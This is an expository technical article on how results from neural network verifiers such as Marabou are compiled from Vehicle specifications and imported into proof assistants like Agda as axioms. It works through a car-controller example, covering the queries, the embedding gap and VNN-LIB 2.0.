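# Importing neural network verifier results into proof assistants as axioms

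## What proof assistants and network verifiers each contribute

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that hardware or software meets its specification. Two kinds of tool are relevant to systems that contain a neural network. A proof assistant is a program for writing formal proofs, which a small core then checks. A network verifier is an automated solver that decides whether a trained network satisfies a property for every input in some region. Engineers can use a proof assistant to show that a drone or a medical device stays safe at every future time, but they cannot load a realistic network into it. A network verifier can handle the network but not the rest of the system. Researchers therefore run the verifier and write its result into the proof assistant as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) presents a specification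 language and compiler, also called Vehicle, that automates this transfer.

### Proof assistants, kernels and axioms

Agda, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle/HOL, Lean and Imandra are proof assistants. The user states a theorem in a formal language and builds a proof of it, often with the help of search procedures. No algorithm can determine, for every statement, whether a proof exists, but checking a finished proof is mechanical because each step must match one of a small number of logical rules. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, give this as the reason to trust a machine to check proofs. A formal proof may run to several megabytes, yet the program that checks it can be short enough for a logician to read through. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, similarly argues that if people need tools to check products, and then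 tools to check those tools, the last tool has to be simple.

A modern proof assistant has a kernel that checks the proofs its search procedures produce. These procedures can be large and full of bugs without doing harm, because the kernel rejects any wrong proof.

A kernel's approval has a precise and limited meaning. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, defines a machine-checked proof as a derivation in a given formal system and adds that he is talking "about derivability, not about truth". The theorem follows from the rules and the axioms, and if someone has added a false axiom, a faultless derivation can end in a false theorem. Suppose a Lean file declares `speed`, a function from times to whole numbers, without defining it. Two more lines give a theorem that rests on an axiom:

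```
axiom speed_limit : ∀ t : Nat, speed t ≤ 50
theorem under_sixty : ∀ t : Nat, speed t ≤ 60 := fun t => Nat.le_trans (speed_limit t) (by decide)
```

The `axiom` line asserts that the speed never exceeds 50. The `theorem` line proves that it never exceeds 60, by chaining `speed t ≤ 50` with `50 ≤ 60`. The kernel checks the chaining and the arithmetic. It does not check the speed limit, and has no means of doing so. (Agda's keyword for such a line is `postulate`.)

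Ordinary Lean developments rely on three standard axioms about the foundations of logic, which mathematicians have long studied. `speed_limit`, by contrast, is a claim about one particular function, and its truth depends on whether the person, instrument or program that supplied the number 50 got it right.

That supplier now belongs to the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for a theorem to hold as intended. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, calls a component trusted if a fault in it can lead to a false theorem, and adversarial if a fault can at most make the proof fail. An adversarial component could be malicious and the theorem would still stand. Under this test, the kernel is trusted and the search procedures are not. The wording of the theorem is always in the trusted base, because no program can tell whether a formal statement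 matches what its author meant.

### What a network verifier decides

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state the verifier's task as follows. A trained network is a function f from m real numbers to n real numbers. The user gives a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs, both usually linear inequalities. The verifier has to decide whether

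∀x. P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

and it does so by hunting for a counterexample, an input x for which P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) fails. The constraints that describe such a counterexample form a query. If the solver finds an input that satisfies the query, it answers SAT and returns the input. If it establishes that none exists, it answers UNSAT. The polarity is easy to get wrong: the user wants the query to have no solution, and an UNSAT verdict is the good news. Someone who writes queries by hand has to negate the desired property first.

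The verifier receives the network in a separate file, normally in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), the standard format for storing trained networks and passing them between tools. The verifier therefore analyses the function it reads from that file. ONNX has no formal semantics. As an example, Cordeiro and colleagues cite its documentation for the convolution operator, which amounts to one sentence saying that the operator takes an input and a filter and computes the output.

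A very small network is enough to show how the search works. Take

N(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1)

where relu(z), the most common building block of modern networks, is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The property is that N(x) < 1.5 for every x between 0 and 2, so the query asks for an x with 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and N(x) ≥ 1.5. A solver can split on whether each relu is active. The unit relu(x) simply returns x throughout the region. When x ≤ 1, relu(x − 1) is 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. When x ≥ 1, the output is x − (x − 1), which is exactly 1. Neither case reaches 1.5, and the verdict is UNSAT. Within each case everything is linear, so a standard routine for linear constraints can settle it. The trouble is the number of cases, which can double with every additional relu, and good solvers owe their speed to discarding most of them unexamined.

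Interval methods avoid the case split by computing a range for each unit's output. On this region, relu(x) lies between 0 and 2 and relu(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the result is inconclusive, even though the property is true. The calculation does not account for both units receiving the same x. Cutting the region into pieces shorter than 0.5 would fix this here, and some recent tools combine bounds with systematic splitting for this reason.

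A verifier is sound if its UNSAT verdicts are always right, and complete if it can settle every query in its language given enough time. Marabou, the verifier that Vehicle calls, uses an algorithm that is both. Marabou is based on SMT solvers, which are general programs for deciding logical combinations of arithmetic constraints. ERAN, which works with bounds, is sound but incomplete, and tools of its kind tend to be faster. According to the Vehicle tutorial, more than a hundred network verifiers exist.

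When a verifier's results are imported as axioms, incompleteness is a less serious problem than unsoundness. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns no answer, which leaves nothing to import, but when it does answer UNSAT, the result is as usable as Marabou's. An unsound verifier can put a false axiom into the proof. Daggitt and colleagues started with Marabou in 2022 because of the properties it could handle rather than its completeness. The steering controller in their example needed an inequality that mentions inputs and outputs together. Interval and bound methods could map a region of inputs to a region of outputs, but could not handle such an inequality.

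### Splitting the safety proof in two

A verdict about N says nothing yet about a machine. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the complete system as W(S(N)). N is the neural network. S is the conventional software that calls the network and acts on its output. W is the world: a model of the physical surroundings in which the software operates. The goal is a safety property Φ of the whole, Φ(W(S(N))). To reach it, one looks for a property ψ of the network alone such that both of these hold:

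ψ(N)

∀f. ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

The network verifier proves ψ(N). A person proves the implication ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))) in the proof assistant. Substituting N for f and using ψ(N) gives Φ(W(S(N))).

The toy network can serve as a controller for a tank that holds 2 litres and loses three quarters of its contents every minute. This tank is W. Once a minute, the software S passes the current level x to the network and lets in f(x) litres, or nothing if f(x) is negative. The next level is then x/4 + max(0, f(x)). Let Φ be the claim that a tank which starts with between 0 and 2 litres never overflows, and let ψ(f) be the earlier property, f(x) < 1.5 for all x between 0 and 2. If the level is at most 2 now, then at most 0.5 litres remain after a minute and less than 1.5 come in, so the new level is below 2. By induction, the tank never overflows. The only fact about the controller that the proof uses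 is ψ(f), which the verifier has already supplied for N.

The implication covers every function f that satisfies ψ, so it doesn't refer to the network's weights. After retraining, the engineer runs the verifier again and keeps the rest of the proof. Finding ψ is often the difficult part. If the tank's ψ allowed inflows of up to 1.6 litres, the level could reach 2.1 and the induction would fail. If ψ required inflows below 0.9, the implication would be easy to prove, but the network would violate ψ, since N(1) = 1.

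Some tools, such as CORA and JuliaReach, analyse the network and its surroundings together and need no ψ. They automatically compute the set of states that the system can reach, step by step. Daggitt and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that the guarantee usually covers a bounded period, and that performance drops quickly as that period or the system grows. Induction in a proof assistant has no such time limit. Daggitt and colleagues also cite an earlier project that split the problem in the way described here. In that project, Teuber and colleagues proved ψ(N) with a solver named NCubeV and the implication in KeYmaera X, a prover for systems that mix software and physics. They combined the two results with pen and paper, so no program checked that both tools used the same ψ.

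The implication has limited value without ψ(N). *Extracting Herbrand trees from Coq* (2013) treats the general case of a program that depends on uncertified components. One can prove U ⇒ V, where U collects the assumptions about the components and V is the program's specification. Such a proof gives no assurance of V, but if V ever fails in practice, at least one component has broken its own specification. For the tank, an overflow would show that the network violates ψ or that the real tank and software differ from W and S.

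### Why the network stays outside the proof assistant

In principle, one could define N weight by weight inside the proof assistant and prove ψ(N) there too. The most obvious obstacle is size. Most proof assistants use excessive memory to represent even very small networks, and the Coq formalisations that Daggitt and colleagues cited in 2022 dealt with networks of 10 or 20 nodes. Daggitt and colleagues' own proof, in Agda, concerned a car controller with over 20,000 nodes. They said the controller's task was easy and called a network of that size "complete overkill" for it, so the figure is evidence only of how large a network their approach can handle.

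The other obstacle, which more memory would not remove, is that a trained network has no parts with a purpose that a person could reason about separately. People prove things about ordinary software by dividing it into such parts and stating a lemma about each. *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) lists this, along with size, among the reasons why the network proof is infeasible in a proof assistant. It adds that even writing down the property over raw inputs and outputs is painful.

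Companies retrain networks as new data comes in and deploy them as files in formats such as ONNX, so a copy inside the proof assistant would become outdated. Vehicle therefore treats the ONNX file as the only authoritative representation of the network. The proof assistant receives an opaque function, which has a type and axioms but no definition to compute with. This also keeps proof development fast, because people recheck their proof files often and a verifier may need hours or days for a large network.

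### Believing, checking or redoing an outside computation

Proof assistants had to deal with results from other programs long before anyone verified neural networks. *Dependently Typed Programming based on Automated Theorem Proving* (Armstrong, Foster and Struth, 2011) describes three approaches (accepting, skeptical and autarkic) and credits the distinction to Barendregt and Barendsen.

Accepting a result means taking the outside program's answer without evidence. The proof assistant PVS has long done this with the SMT solver Yices. Beeson, in *Mixing Computations and Proofs* (2016), calls this the believer's approach and considers it too dangerous for most computer algebra systems. Such a system may divide an equation by c, drop the condition that c is nonzero, and reach a false conclusion.

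A skeptic requires evidence from the outside program and checks it inside the proof assistant. Beeson distinguishes two cases. In the first, a short witness is enough, however the program found it. For example, one divisor shows that a large number is not prime. In the second, the proof assistant must retrace the computation step by step. A SAT verdict on a network belongs to the first case, since the witness is an input and anyone can run the network on it and check the output. An UNSAT verdict belongs to the second. It covers infinitely many inputs, so no single input can confirm it, and the solver would have to emit a certificate, which is a record of its reasoning that a simpler program can check.

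The autarkic approach uses no outside program. Someone writes the algorithm in the proof assistant's own language, proves once that it is correct, and can then rely on every run. Armstrong and colleagues regard this as the ideal but note that someone has to build an efficient solver all over again. In practice, proof assistants often compile the verified algorithm and run it outside the kernel for speed, so users have to trust a compiler and an operating system, which Beeson calls "a minor scandal".

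An axiom that records a network verifier's verdict is a case of acceptance. By Szeider's test, the trusted computing base then includes the verifier, the program that turns the specification into queries, the code that reads the ONNX file, and the code that writes the axiom. The last is easy to overlook. Szeider discusses a geometry result for which Subercaseaux and colleagues ran ordinary logic solvers, passed every certificate to a formally verified checker outside Lean, and recorded the verdict in Lean as an axiom. Although the evidence was very strong, a script wrote the proposition that the axiom asserted, and no proof connected that proposition to the checker's verdict.

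Armstrong and colleagues raise a further objection to acceptance, that in constructive systems such as Agda a proof is also a program and someone may want to run it, which an axiom does not allow. This matters little for ψ, an inequality that the safety proof uses and never executes. The growth of the trusted base matters more, and it can happen without anyone noticing. *From Solvers to Research*, a 2026 survey of AI-driven formal mathematics, recommends that for every external call people *From Solvers to Research* (2026)

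 addresses should preserve the versioned input, the assumptions, the encoding, the output and the status of any certificate. For an imported verdict, that means the exact ONNX file, the specification, the queries generated from it and the solver's answer to each one.

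## Turning a safety claim about a whole system into solver queries

Daggitt and colleagues use a car on a straight road in a crosswind as the running example in their work on Vehicle. The example is small enough to follow from the claim about the road to the inequalities that the solver receives.

The problem is older than neural network verification. In *The use of a formal simulator to verify a simple real time control program*, Boyer, Green and Moore (1990) gave a machine-checked proof that a simulated vehicle never strays more than three units from its course, and that it returns to the course if the wind stays steady for at least four sampling intervals. Their model used integers. In the version in the Imandra proof assistant's documentation, the wind changes by −1, 0 or 1 at each step, and the controller receives only the signs of the current and previous positions.

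Daggitt and colleagues changed the model in 2022. Quantities became rational numbers, a sensor now reports the position with an error of up to 0.25, and the controller is a neural network. They kept the claim about staying within three units and left out the one about returning to the course, which an inaccurate sensor rules out. (Their 2026 paper attributes the sensor error to the 1990 theorem, but Imandra's version of the original has none.)

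### From the road to the controller

The road is 6 units wide and its centre line is at position 0, so the car is on the road when its position is between −3 and 3. Four numbers describe the state: the wind speed w, the position p, the sideways velocity v and the latest sensor reading s. All of them start at 0. At each step the wind speed shifts by some amount g, at most 1 in either direction, and the sensor makes an error e. With a prime marking each new value, the updates are

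w' = w + g'

p' = p + v + w'

s' = p' + e'

v' = v + c(s', s)

The controller c takes the new and previous readings and returns a change in velocity. The model does not limit the wind speed or the car's velocity.

In Agda, the system property Φ is this theorem:

```
finalState-onRoad : ∀ xs → All ValidObservation xs → OnRoad (finalState xs)
```

Here `xs` is a list of observations, each consisting of a wind shift and a sensor error, and `finalState` applies the updates for the whole list. The list can have any length, so the theorem covers every future step. It doesn't cover the time between steps, because the model only represents the state at each step.

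To find out what the controller has to do, follow the car for one more step. Its next position is p'' = p' + v' + w''. Substituting the updates for v' and w'' gives

p'' = p' + v + c(s', s) + w' + g''

The second update equation implies that v + w' = p' − p, so

p'' = 2p' − p + c(s', s) + g''

The velocity and the wind speed have dropped out. This is why the controller can manage with two readings and no measurement of the wind. Now let

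δ = c(s', s) + 2s' − s

and replace each reading by the position plus its error. The positions cancel too, which leaves

p'' = −2e' + e + δ + g''

The sensor errors contribute at most 0.5 + 0.25 and the wind shift at most 1. For the car to stay within 3, δ may contribute at most 1.25. The readings themselves stay within 3.25 as long as the car is on the road, because the sensor is off by at most 0.25. This gives the network property ψ:

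|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25

The controller c(x, y) = y − 2x would make δ zero. It cancels the car's drift and its distance from the centre, so only the latest wind shift and the sensor errors move the car off the centre line. The network therefore only has to stay within 1.25 of this linear function.

In general, if the road has half-width R, the wind shifts by at most W and the sensor is off by at most E, the network's allowance is R − W − 3E. Doubling the sensor error would reduce the allowance from 1.25 to 0.5. An error of two thirds would reduce it to zero, and no network could satisfy the strict inequality.

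The bound on δ holds only for readings within 3.25 of 0, and the readings are in that range only if the car has stayed on the road so far. Induction closes this gap. One induction hypothesis that works is |p| ≤ 3, |s − p| ≤ 0.25 and |p + v + w| ≤ 2, where p + v + w is the car's next position if the wind does not shift. All three bounds hold at the start, where everything is 0. If they hold now, the new position differs from p + v + w by at most 1, so it is within 3 of 0. Both readings are then within 3.25 of 0, so ψ applies, and the new value of the sum is −2e' + e + δ, which is again within 2 of 0.

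Imandra's proof of the original theorem uses a list of 13 "good" combinations of the position and the value of w + v. In each combination, the two numbers add up to between −2 and 2. The list is the same hypothesis in whole numbers, restricted to the cases the proof needs.

### A bound with no slack

The allowances add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3, exactly the half-width of the road. A small error in the network can therefore put the car off the road by the same amount. Suppose δ is always 1.26 instead of staying below 1.25, so that c(x, y) = y − 2x + 1.26. Three steps are enough:

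| Step | Wind shift | Position | Sensor error | Reading | New velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.76 | −0.25 | 0.51 | 1.25 |
| 3 | +1 | 3.01 | – | – | – |

The wind and the sensor both stay within their limits, and the car ends up 0.01 off the road. With δ = 1.25 + ε, it ends up at 3 + ε. The proof would no longer cover a network that breaks the bound at only one pair of readings, though the network might still be safe in practice, since that pair would have to occur together with unfavourable errors and wind.

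This matters because a solver's verdict can be wrong by a small numerical amount. Solvers often treat the network as a function on the real numbers, but the deployed network rounds at every operation. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that writing the specification over rational numbers compromises soundness for this reason.

The remedy is to have the solver verify a slightly tighter bound than the proof needs. If the verified bound is 1.24, the calculation shows that the car stays within 2.99 and its readings within 3.24. The car then stays on the road even if the deployed network exceeds the verified bound by up to 0.01. The safety proof needs only one extra line, showing that a number below 1.24 is also below 1.25. A margin of this size protects against rounding, but not against a bug that makes the solver overlook a large violation.

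### Writing the property in Vehicle

Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda*, a chapter of the official tutorial, contains a specification for the car. With different names, it can look like this:

```
type Readings = Tensor Real [2]
now    = 0
before = 1

@network
controller : Readings -> Tensor Real [1]

inRange : Readings -> Bool
inRange r = -3.25 <= r ! now <= 3.25 and -3.25 <= r ! before <= 3.25

delta : Readings -> Real
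delta r = controller r ! 0 + 2 * (r ! now) - (r ! before)

@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall r . inRange r => -1.25 < delta r < 1.25
```

A tensor is an array of numbers, here a list of two, and `r ! now` looks up one of its entries. A tensor's type includes its size, so the compiler rejects an expression such as `r ! 2`, which would look up a third entry. The `@network` line declares only a name and a type. The user supplies the ONNX file when running the compiler and can replace it without changing the specification. Similarly, `@parameter` and `@dataset` declare values that the user supplies from outside. `@property` marks the statement to verify.

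The specification contains only ψ, so the wind, the road and the velocity do not appear.

A network trained on data alone is unlikely to satisfy ψ everywhere. Vehicle can also compile the specification into a loss function, a number that training tries to make small. Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, describes one such translation, in which true becomes 0, false becomes 1, and "or" becomes multiplication. One true alternative is then enough to make the whole expression 0. Training with this loss pushes the network towards the property but does not guarantee it, so the solver still has to check the result:

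```
vehicle verify --specification car.vcl --network controller:car.onnx \
  --verifier Marabou --cache car-result
```

### From the specification to two queries

Daggitt and colleagues (2022) trace the car specification through the compiler. Vehicle first reads the network's type from the ONNX file and compares it with the declaration. For the car, the network must have two inputs and one output. This check catches a network with the wrong number of inputs, but not one whose training data had the two readings in the opposite order, because both orders have the same type.

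The compiler then normalises the specification, which means that it replaces every defined name with its definition and every quantifier over a tensor with quantifiers over single numbers. The result is one formula:

∀ a b. (−3.25 ≤ a ≤ 3.25 and −3.25 ≤ b ≤ 3.25) ⇒ −1.25 < c(a, b) + 2a − b < 1.25

(The paper prints the bounds at this stage with their signs swapped, as 3.25 ≤ a ≤ −3.25. No number satisfies that, so a query with those bounds would be UNSAT for any network at all. The finished queries in the paper have the signs right.)

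Next, the compiler negates the formula to describe a counterexample:

∃ a b. −3.25 ≤ a ≤ 3.25 and −3.25 ≤ b ≤ 3.25 and (c(a, b) + 2a − b ≤ −1.25 or c(a, b) + 2a − b ≥ 1.25)

The original inequality was strict, so a value of exactly 1.25 counts as a violation.

A Marabou query is a list of constraints that must all hold at once, so it cannot contain an "or". The compiler therefore rewrites the formula in disjunctive normal form, as a series of alternatives that contain only "and", and turns each alternative into a separate query. The car example needs two queries, one for each direction in which the controller can be wrong. A specification with many nested alternatives can produce exponentially many queries.

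The specification represents the controller as a function, c(a, b), but a solver query represents it as a relation between the input variables x₀ and x₁ and the output variable y₀, with the ONNX file determining which combinations of values are possible. To convert the function to this form, the compiler replaces c(a, b) with y₀, adds the equations x₀ = a and x₁ = b, and uses them to remove a and b. If a specification applies the network to the same input more than once, the compiler merges the applications, because each extra one would add another copy of the network to the query and could increase the solving time exponentially.

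Both finished queries contain the bounds −3.25 ≤ x₀ ≤ 3.25 and −3.25 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3.25. The last constraint differs:

Query 1: 2x₀ − x₁ + y₀ ≤ −1.25

Query 2: 2x₀ − x₁ + y₀ ≥ 1.25

Daggitt and colleagues' controller has over 20,000 nodes in three densely connected layers, and its weights are all different and nonzero. Marabou proved both queries UNSAT in about 20 seconds on a mid-range laptop. The property needs both verdicts because an UNSAT answer to the first query alone would not rule out an error in the other direction. Vehicle records how the verdicts combine in a tree of "and" and "or" nodes with the queries as leaves. It stores the tree and the verdicts in the verification cache, and later generates the proof-assistant code from that cache.

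### The embedding gap

The queries above assume that the network takes its readings in metres. Most networks don't. They train better when all inputs lie in a similar range, so engineers rescale the measurements first. In the 2025 version of the example by Daggitt and colleagues, positions between −4 and 4 metres become numbers between 0 and 1:

```
normalise : Readings -> Readings
normalise r = [ (r ! now + 4) / 8, (r ! before + 4) / 8 ]
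```

The specification then applies the network to `normalise r` instead of `r`. Everything else stays in metres, including the range of 3.25 and the allowance of 1.25.

The solver still needs constraints on the numbers that enter the network. A reading of −3.25 metres becomes 0.75/8 = 0.09375, and a reading of 3.25 metres becomes 7.25/8 = 0.90625. Going the other way, the current reading in metres is 8x₀ − 4 and the previous one is 8x₁ − 4, so

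2(8x₀ − 4) − (8x₁ − 4) + y₀ = 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ − 4

Adding 4 to both sides of each violation gives the two queries that appear in full in Daggitt's slides:

Query 1: 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75

Query 2: −16x₀ + 8x₁ − y₀ ≤ −5.25

with x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625 in both. A road engineer could check the figure 3.25 against the width of the road and the accuracy of the sensor. Nobody would recognise the road in 2.75 and −5.25.

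Daggitt and colleagues describe the general case with two extra functions. An embedding e turns meaningful quantities into the network's inputs, and an unembedding u turns its outputs back into meaningful quantities. For the car, u changes nothing because the network already outputs a change in velocity. The safety proof is about the whole controller, u(N(e(x))), but the solver examines only N. Someone therefore has to prove that if N satisfies the solver's constraints, the whole controller satisfies ψ.

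The paper calls the lack of a practical method for this step the "embedding gap". Network verifiers are not built to reason about arbitrary calculations in e and u, or about quantities that are not continuous. In a proof assistant, the user would have to write out the constraints on N by hand, which could mean tens of thousands of constraints for a network that reads images. Vehicle derives the constraints from the specification. It also translates counterexamples back into the terms of the original problem. For example, if the solver finds a counterexample with x₀ = 0.9, Vehicle reports a current reading of 3.2 metres.

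In the car example, the user's variables can be removed by hand. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024) explain in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* why the general case is harder. Suppose the user writes a condition on two numbers a₀ and a₁ and applies the network to their sum and their difference. For an ordinary SMT solver, a compiler could declare a₀ and a₁ as extra variables and leave the algebra to the solver. But the standard query format for networks allows only the networks' own variables, because most network verifiers use techniques that require this restriction. The compiler therefore has to solve x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁ itself, where x₀ and x₁ are the network's inputs, and then replace a₀ with (x₀ + x₁)/2 and a₁ with (x₀ − x₁)/2 in the user's condition.

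Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such systems of equations, takes time proportional to the cube of the number of variables in the worst case. Even MNIST, a toy problem in machine learning, uses images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and 784 cubed is almost half a billion. Vehicle avoids most of this work by treating a tensor as a single variable for as long as it can. If an equation determines a whole image, the compiler substitutes the whole image at once. It breaks the tensor into rows, and then into single numbers, only when no such equation exists.

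In Daggitt and colleagues' experiments, compilation time grew linearly as the inputs increased from 100 to 6,000 numbers, for two common kinds of specification. When they forced the compiler to work number by number, the time became impractical even for fairly small networks. They also compiled a specification of ten properties for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The specification includes the normalisation and states its conditions in units such as radians and metres per second. The compiler turned it into 42 queries in about half a second.

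Vehicle could not do this at first. The 2022 compiler could not rewrite even x₀ = v + 2 as v = x₀ − 2, and it would have rejected the normalised car specification for the same reason. Two other specification languages, DNNV and CAISAR, allow only a restricted class of transformations between the user's variables and the network's inputs, so in general their users cannot include the normalisation.

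### Specifications that Vehicle rejects

Vehicle makes queries easier to write, but it cannot make the solver answer new kinds of question. The first kind it has to refuse mixes "for all" and "there exists" in a nested way. Consider the requirement that for every current reading there is some previous reading at which the controller steers left:

∀ x. ∃ y. c(x, y) < 0

A counterexample would be an x for which c(x, y) ≥ 0 for every y. The solver can search for an x, but a query cannot express the check over every y that each candidate needs, so the compiler reports an error.

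In 2022 the compiler rejected any property that contained both "for all" and "there exists". The current algorithm accepts a statement of each kind joined by "and", because it can send them to the solver separately. It also accepts some nested cases, such as "for every x, if there exists a y with P, then Q". Because the "there exists" is in the condition, this means the same as "for every x and every y, if P then Q".

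Non-linear terms are the other reason for rejection. Marabou accepts only sums of variables multiplied by constants, so a specification can't multiply the controller's output by the car's position or include the square of a distance. A user can often replace a curved region with a polygon that contains it. If the property holds on the polygon, it also holds on the original region, but the check may fail because the network violates the property only in the added area. Some newer solvers, such as NCubeV, accept polynomials, and the algorithm of Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey can pass non-linear constraints on to them.

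A similar limit applies to the embedding. The compiler must recover the user's variables from the network's inputs, and how much it can recover depends on the algebra system it uses. With linear algebra alone, it can undo a change of units or a normalisation, but it cannot recover a position from its square.

The offending expression can be hard to find in a long specification. Some of Vehicle's examples exceed 300 lines, and a non-linear term may arise only when one function passes its result to another. Vehicle therefore runs its type checker again with different rules, so that the type of each expression records whether the expression is linear and which quantifiers it contains. If the specification is non-linear, for example, the type checker's output amounts to a proof of this, which the compiler turns into an error message showing where the non-linearity starts.

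### VNN-LIB 2.0

Early versions of Vehicle wrote queries in Marabou's own notation. The current algorithm writes them in VNN-LIB, the format that many network verifiers share. Daggitt announced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB in December 2025 (*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*), and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out its theory.

A query in version 1.0 was a list of assertions about variables whose names began with X for inputs and Y for outputs. It could describe only one network, with one input and one output. The standard had no formal grammar, so solvers accepted incompatible variants of it. It also did not define the mathematical problem that a query stood for. Sources disagree on whether version 1.0 could express linear arithmetic, which the car's queries need because they add multiples of the inputs to the output. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The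 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list it among the things that version 1.0 could not express, whereas Roy and colleagues write that version 1.0 had the same arithmetic as version 2.0.

In version 2.0 a query starts with the version number and then declares its networks. The rest of the car's first query looks like this:

```
(declare-network controller
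  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.09375) (<= X[0] 0.90625)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.09375) (<= X[1] 0.90625)))
(assert (<= (+ (- (* 16.0 X[0]) (* 8.0 X[1])) Y[0]) 2.75))
```

The word `real` in the declarations is new. It permits the solver to treat the network as a function on the real numbers, so the verdict may be wrong for the network as it actually runs. A user who doesn't want to permit this writes a type such as `float32`, which requires the solver to reason about 32-bit floating-point numbers. Roy and colleagues included `real` so that the standard wouldn't exclude the many existing solvers that reason about real numbers. The declaration doesn't make any solver more accurate, but it shows the reader of a query that a margin such as the 0.01 in the car example may be necessary.

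A query can now refer to several networks, or to the same network several times. For example, showing that the car steers about equally hard to the left and to the right means comparing c(x, y) with −c(−x, −y), which applies the same network twice. People used to get around the old limit by merging two copies into a single ONNX file, so the file they verified was not the file they deployed. In version 2.0, they declare two networks and mark the second as `equal-to` the first, so the solver can reuse results about one copy for the other. The keyword `isomorphic-to` covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Queries can also refer to values inside the network.

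VNN-LIB 2.0 gives queries a formal semantics. A query, together with its network files, is satisfiable if some assignment of values to the networks' inputs makes all the assertions true. Evaluating the assertions requires knowing what function each file computes, but ONNX has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues therefore list what a definition of ONNX would have to provide, including its number types and the function that each file represents, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list. They call a definition that supplies everything on the list a network theory. A new ONNX release then requires a new network theory but no change to VNN-LIB. They also formalised the whole VNN-LIB standard in Agda, which makes it possible in principle to prove a compiler such as Vehicle correct. A working group has been preparing a formal semantics for a subset of ONNX since 2024 but, according to Roy and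 colleagues, has not announced a release date.

Solver developers have begun to adopt VNN-LIB 2.0. At the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, every benchmark in the regular track was available in the new version. The solvers could handle most of these files and fell back on version 1.0 when they met a construct they did not support. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 in 2027. The standard also defines a common command-line interface for starting a solver and checking which features it supports, so a compiler that follows the standard no longer needs separate code for each solver.

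## Importing the solver's verdict into Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra

`vehicle verify` returns a verdict on the network. A second command, `vehicle export`, then writes the property to a file in a proof assistant's language, in a form that later proofs can use. Daggitt and colleagues exported the car specification to four proof assistants and proved in each that the car never leaves the road.

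### What the two commands write

With the option `--cache car-result`, `vehicle verify` leaves behind a folder, the verification cache. A page of the manual, Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, lists its contents. For the car's property `safe` they are:

| File or folder | Contents |
|---|---|
| `.vcl-cache-index` | The names of the properties, and the path and hash of the specification, the network and any datasets |
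| `safe-query1.txt`, `safe-query2.txt` | The two queries for the solver |
| `safe.vcl-plan` | Instructions for combining the answers to the queries into a verdict on the property |
| `safe.vcl-result` | The verdict: true or false |
| `safe-assignments` | Any counterexamples that the solver found |

A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, so changing a single weight in the network changes the hash. The cache does not contain a copy of the network or a record of the solver's reasoning.

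Users can also run compilation and verification separately. `vehicle compile queries` writes the index, the queries and the plan without starting a solver, and `vehicle verify` accepts the resulting folder in place of a specification. An engineer can then read the queries before running a solver on them for hours.

The second command needs only the cache, a target language and a name for the output:

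```
vehicle export --target Agda --cache car-result --output CarSpec.agda
```

In the generated file, ordinary definitions from the specification, such as the range of the readings and the formula for δ, become ordinary definitions in the proof assistant, with any parameter values filled in. The network becomes an opaque function, and the property becomes a statement about that function. The four systems differ most in how they accept this statement. A comment at the top records the version of Vehicle that produced the file and warns against editing it by hand.

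The cache is optional. Leaving out `--cache` turns every property into a plain postulate, according to Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP* (interactive theorem prover, another name for a proof assistant). An engineer can then start the safety proof while the network is still in training, but the exported file doesn't show whether anyone has run a solver.

The extracts below keep the names from the car specification and leave out most of the library notation for tensors and constants. In the real files, a constant such as 3.25 appears as the fraction 13/4, often wrapped in a zero-dimensional tensor because that is how Vehicle represents single numbers internally.

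### Agda

```
{-# OPTIONS --allow-exec #-}

postulate controller : Readings → Tensor ℚ (1 ∷ [])

abstract
  safe : ∀ r → InRange r → (- 5/4 < delta r) × (delta r < 5/4)
  safe = checkSpecification record { cache = "car-result" }
```

The `postulate` line introduces the network as a function from two rational numbers to one. The lines under `abstract` have the form of a normal Agda theorem, with a name, a type that states the property (`×` means "and"), and a term after the equals sign that must prove it. Here the term is a call to `checkSpecification`, a macro from the small Agda library that accompanies Vehicle. A macro is a program that Agda runs while checking a file to supply a missing term. The keyword `abstract` hides the body of the definition from later proofs, so they can use `safe` only through its type.

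The induction step of the safety proof applies `safe` to the two sensor readings to get the bound on δ.

The macro runs `vehicle validate` to supply its term. Agda permits this only with the `--allow-exec` option, because a macro could otherwise run any program on the computer of someone who only wants to check a proof. `vehicle validate` reads the cache index, finds the network and datasets, recomputes their hashes and compares them with the stored ones. It exits with an error if a file has been changed, moved or renamed.

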